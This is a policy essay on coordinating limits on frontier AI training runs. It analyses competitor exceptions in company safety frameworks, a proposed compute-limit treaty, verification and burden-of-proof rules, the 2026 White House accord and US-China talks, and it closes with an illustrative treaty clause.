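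Under California's SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same 10^26-operation threshold as SB 53 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

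These laws require disclosure regardless of what a developer's rivals do, but none of them limits the size of a training run. This makes sense because a developer usually loses much less by filing a report than by holding back while its rival trains. A national cap on training runs could also apply regardless of what rivals do. Developers in that country would then not have to guess what one another were doing, but they would still have to guess about rivals abroad.

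### Company promises with an exception for rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to such a pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

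Holden Karnofsky, who takes significant responsibility for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company gave the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied by quoting an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delays "if needed" without mentioning an exception for cases where competitors kept going. A drafter can avoid this kind of dispute by putting the exception in the same sentence as the promise.

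OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer produces a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser, since the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

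If developers promise to pause only when they have a significant lead, the promise can bind at most one of them at a time, because two developers can't both be well ahead, and it binds none of them in a close race. The promise is still useful when one developer is far ahead, since that developer can stop to make its model safer with little risk of losing its lead.

### A treaty that binds rivals together

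*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full text for the treaty that MIRI proposes. Every member would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

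The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

If one member breached the agreement, the others would still have to keep to their limits. The violator could face sanctions, the loss of its AI hardware and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

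| Text | Main duty | If a rival goes ahead | Who judges the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify at 10^25 FLOP | No change | Nobody needs to |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish safety information and report incidents | No change | Nobody needs to |
| Anthropic's policy | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Must pause only with a significant lead | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | Match safeguards to a model's capabilities | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level | OpenAI |
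| Google DeepMind's framework | Match safeguards to a model's capabilities | May not adopt the protocols | Google DeepMind |
| Draft treaty | No runs above 10^24 FLOP | Limits stay, and the violator faces penalties | Initially the United States and China |

### The trigger

If a duty is triggered by planned compute, a developer can check whether it applies before starting a run, provided the rule defines how to count compute. The draft treaty counts a run's operations both as the chips perform them and as the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, then uses the higher total, so a developer can't get under the limit by changing its number format.

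Fixed thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, and the draft treaty's review conferences would be three years apart. The draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. This keeps the limit useful, but a run that was legal when it started could become illegal before it finished.

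If the duty depends on what rivals do, the trigger should be a specific act, such as completing a run above 10^26 FLOP, because "competitors are racing" could describe anything from a secret run to a hiring campaign. The clause should also name the competitors it covers. If each of ten rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will, so a duty that lapses when *any* competitor goes ahead would probably lapse.

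### What counts as evidence about rivals

A clause could release a developer from its duty if it sincerely believes a rival is training, if it has good evidence of this, or only if an inspector has confirmed it. Sincere belief is too weak a standard because it rewards a developer for not checking. Requiring confirmation prevents developers from dropping the duty carelessly, but a developer such as OpenAI could rarely confirm what safeguards a rival uses internally. A company under pressure might then rewrite its promise instead of keeping it.

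The draft treaty allows a state to take protective action on "credible evidence". This wording lets the state use secret intelligence and respond quickly, but one government might consider a 20% chance credible while another might require 80%.

Parties can more easily agree that a rival's capacity for a large run, its silence, or an anonymous claim about its plans may justify an inquiry but does not release anyone from a limit. The clause should also exclude a rival's response to the developer's own breach as grounds for release. Otherwise a developer could start a run, wait for its rival to react, and then cite the reaction as an excuse.

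Drafters also need to protect the sources of evidence. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring, and the seven that ban concealment, were all in bilateral treaties. MIRI's draft would apply both rules to every member, which would be new for a multilateral treaty.

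### Who judges the evidence

A developer that judges for itself whether rivals are racing can act quickly and use information it couldn't show to outsiders. But it is also deciding whether to release itself from a burdensome promise. Even honest developers can get this wrong. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is racing, there is a 41% chance that at least one starts a run because of that mistake. Its run then gives the others a real reason to start theirs.

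A national regulator has less to gain from a particular company's run, but it may want its own country's companies to win and usually can't inspect foreign sites. A joint body can do both jobs more fairly if its members don't control the result. Under the draft treaty, every member of the governing council must agree to an inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

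By contrast, a single state could decide that the evidence justified an attack on a data centre. The draft requires the state to try other measures first, except in an emergency, and the council would review the attack afterwards. But a finding against the attacker would again need consensus, so the United States or China could block it. Justifying an attack should be harder than getting an inspection, but under these rules it could be easier.

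Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not used their right to demand an inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. Because monitors can raise false alarms, the trigger should not also release other developers from their limits.

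The best choice of inspectors depends on the number of parties. In two-party treaties, 95% of the inspection arrangements in the data relied on the parties' own inspectors. For example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors almost half the time. An AI inspectorate may struggle to hire inspectors because of pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

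### The burden of proof

When evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that its rival broke the limit, the developer stays bound whenever the rival hides a breach well. If the rival must prove that it complied, it cannot do so, because nobody can show that there is no hidden site anywhere. A fairer rule would require each developer to account for its declared chips and anyone who alleges a hidden site to provide evidence of it.

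A presumption can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. The EU's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP only requires a provider to explain why its model is an exception. Under the draft treaty, unauthorised work above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent, but a developer that exceeded the limit through careless accounting could face the same accusation as one that did so deliberately.

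The more harm a second run would do, the stronger the proof of a rival's run should be. With the payoffs from the earlier assurance game and no smaller run available, a developer considering only its own interests should go ahead if there is more than a 25% chance that its rival is doing so. If each run also does expected harm of 10 units to outsiders, the threshold rises to 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". With harm of 20 units, it rises to 75%, closer to the "clear and convincing" evidence that American courts require in some serious cases.

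### While the evidence is ambiguous

A state accused under the draft treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter and the council ordered an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI can change quickly.

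Even a six-day procedure is too slow to stop a breach at a large site. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so only inspectors or equipment already at the site could stop it in time. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same site would need 29 days, and the procedure would take up about a fifth of that time. A site ten times larger would reach the higher limit in less than three days. The deadlines in a rule should therefore depend on the size of the largest sites it covers.

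If a limit lapses whenever someone makes a complaint, a developer that wants to train can make one. If the limit stays in place, an honest developer may wait while its rival finishes. Pausing the disputed work reduces both problems but gives rivals a way to interrupt each other. The draft treaty allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country. If all 20 took place at the same site and each stopped work for six days, the site would lose 120 days. A pause therefore needs a short time limit, and complaints made without evidence should carry a penalty. The waiting developer can prepare its data and reserve chips so that it loses less time if inspectors confirm the breach.

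### When the duty lapses and returns

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or end the treaty. A similar rule for training runs would deter violations, because the violator would lose the benefit of its rival's restraint. But if one party broke the limit anyway, its rival would be free to do the same, and the public could face two dangerous runs instead of one.

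OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards only partway, because they must stay stronger than those of the developer that prompted the change. But if every company had the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

The draft treaty makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still attack its facilities if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop one withdrawal from starting a race. But they admit that similar pressure failed with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Governments may also refuse to join a treaty that is so hard to leave.

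The rule also has to say when a suspended limit returns. Otherwise a single violation can end restraint permanently, because each side can cite the other's latest run as its reason to continue. An expiry date on the suspension forces someone to reconsider it. Deciding what to do about models trained above the limit is harder. If the limit returns at once, the violator keeps a model that its rival can't match, but if the rival catches up first, there are two models above the limit. Making the violator delete its model or lock it away would avoid both problems, provided inspectors could be confident that no other copies remained.

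### The dispute over pacing AI development

In 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking governments to pace frontier AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but the other two depend on rivals agreeing to take part.

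The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to the letter with a more cautious plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this would accelerate AI or create severe risks, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would therefore prepare first, through measures such as improving verification technology, increasing transparency about automated research and extending the American lead over China. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

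Fist and colleagues want measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks never materialised, and that wouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or countries. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but preparation alone doesn't stop a dangerous training run. Extending the American lead might also give the United States less reason to make a deal.

Opponents of restraint argue that it would help less careful rivals. President Trump has insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories need to keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses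 of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Their case is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, instead wants Congress to pause advanced AI development urgently.

| Question in dispute | What it concerns | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would China continue if American developers slowed down? | Facts about rivals | Its response to a limited offer, followed by inspections |
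| How soon would China catch up? | Facts about rivals | Chip counts and tests of both countries' models |
| Would automated research make AI dangerous quickly? | Facts about AI | Experiments and company data |
| How much risk is acceptable for faster economic or medical progress? | Values | Argument about whose gains and losses matter |
| How much does it matter which country leads? | Both | Evidence about what each would do, then a judgement about its importance |

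Estimates of how far China lags vary partly because people measure different things. Scher and colleagues suggested in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Both could be right if Chinese developers use foreign chips or get better results from fewer chips. But a longer American lead would weaken the argument that a short pause would give it away.

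Perfect information about rivals would settle only some of these disagreements. Suppose two officials would each support a pause if China were at least 75% likely to hold back, but one puts the chance at 60% and the other at 90%. Reliable inspections could resolve their disagreement. If both put the chance at 80%, but one requires 75% and the other 90%, they disagree about how bad it would be to pause when China does not, or to continue when China holds back. That disagreement may come from their values or from different beliefs about the dangers of AI.

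### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

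The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

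These promises don't depend on what competitors do, but they are difficult to enforce. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either. The accord also sets no compute threshold, and the auditors' job is to check safety controls, not to look for large training runs. A developer that is 60% sure its rival is holding back would therefore learn little from the rival's audit about whether that is true.

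The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so some companies have been wary of discussing even safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks White House approval of these meetings greatly reduces the legal risk in practice, though he accepts it isn't a formal waiver. The agreement doesn't mention pacing, so a company would take a larger risk by using the meetings to agree on a limit for training runs.

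### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). But public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

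Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier position. KJZZ reported no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

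China's account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

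None of these announcements limits training runs or requires advance notice of them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries first make a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and notify each other before large runs. An incident channel would be useful in that second stage, but it would warn a rival only after something had gone wrong.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any existing agreement. It assumes two developers and an inspectorate that both accept.

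1. Neither developer may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting all stages and sites together. Each must notify the inspectorate 14 days before starting a run above 10^25 FLOP.
2. If a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer presents evidence of a breach, the suspected developer must pause the disputed work and explain it within 36 hours. If the inspectors aren't satisfied, it must admit them within another 24 hours.
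3. The limit continues to bind both developers during the inquiry. The pause ends after ten days unless the inspectors find a breach.
4. If the inspectors conclude that a breach is at least 75% likely, the other developer may do one run no larger than the run they found. It must still give notice and maintain its safeguards.
5. This permission lasts 90 days unless the inspectors renew it. It ends earlier if they confirm that the violator has stopped and locked away its model. The other developer must then stop at 10^26 FLOP, or lock away its own model if it has already passed that figure.

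If the developer finds no sign of a rival's run, it has no evidence to give the inspectors and the limit stays in force, even though the developer still thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is going ahead. It may do a smaller run below 10^26 FLOP after giving notice. With the earlier payoffs, a smaller run was already its best choice at a credence of 0.60, so the clause leaves the developer no worse off if that run fits under the limit.

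Suppose a power meter detects what looks like training at a rival's site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The inspectors think a breach is 50% likely, which is too low to release the other developer from its own obligation. The rival must pause the work, but if it secretly continued until inspectors arrived 60 hours later, it could complete about 9% of a 10^26 FLOP run. When they arrive, the inspectors rerun some of the declared work. If this produces the same power pattern, they have an innocent explanation and the work can resume. If the rival refuses to admit them, it breaks the access rule, but the refusal alone doesn't prove that it was training.

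**A confirmed breach**

The inspectors find records of a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP run by the rival and put the chance of a breach at 95%. The other developer may then do a run of the same size, which would take 43 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the rival locks away its model on day 20, the developer has used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and can continue only up to 10^26. If the rival does so on day 35, the developer has used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and must lock away its model too. The developer doesn't have to use the permission, and it shouldn't if a second dangerous model would harm the public more than falling behind would harm the developer.
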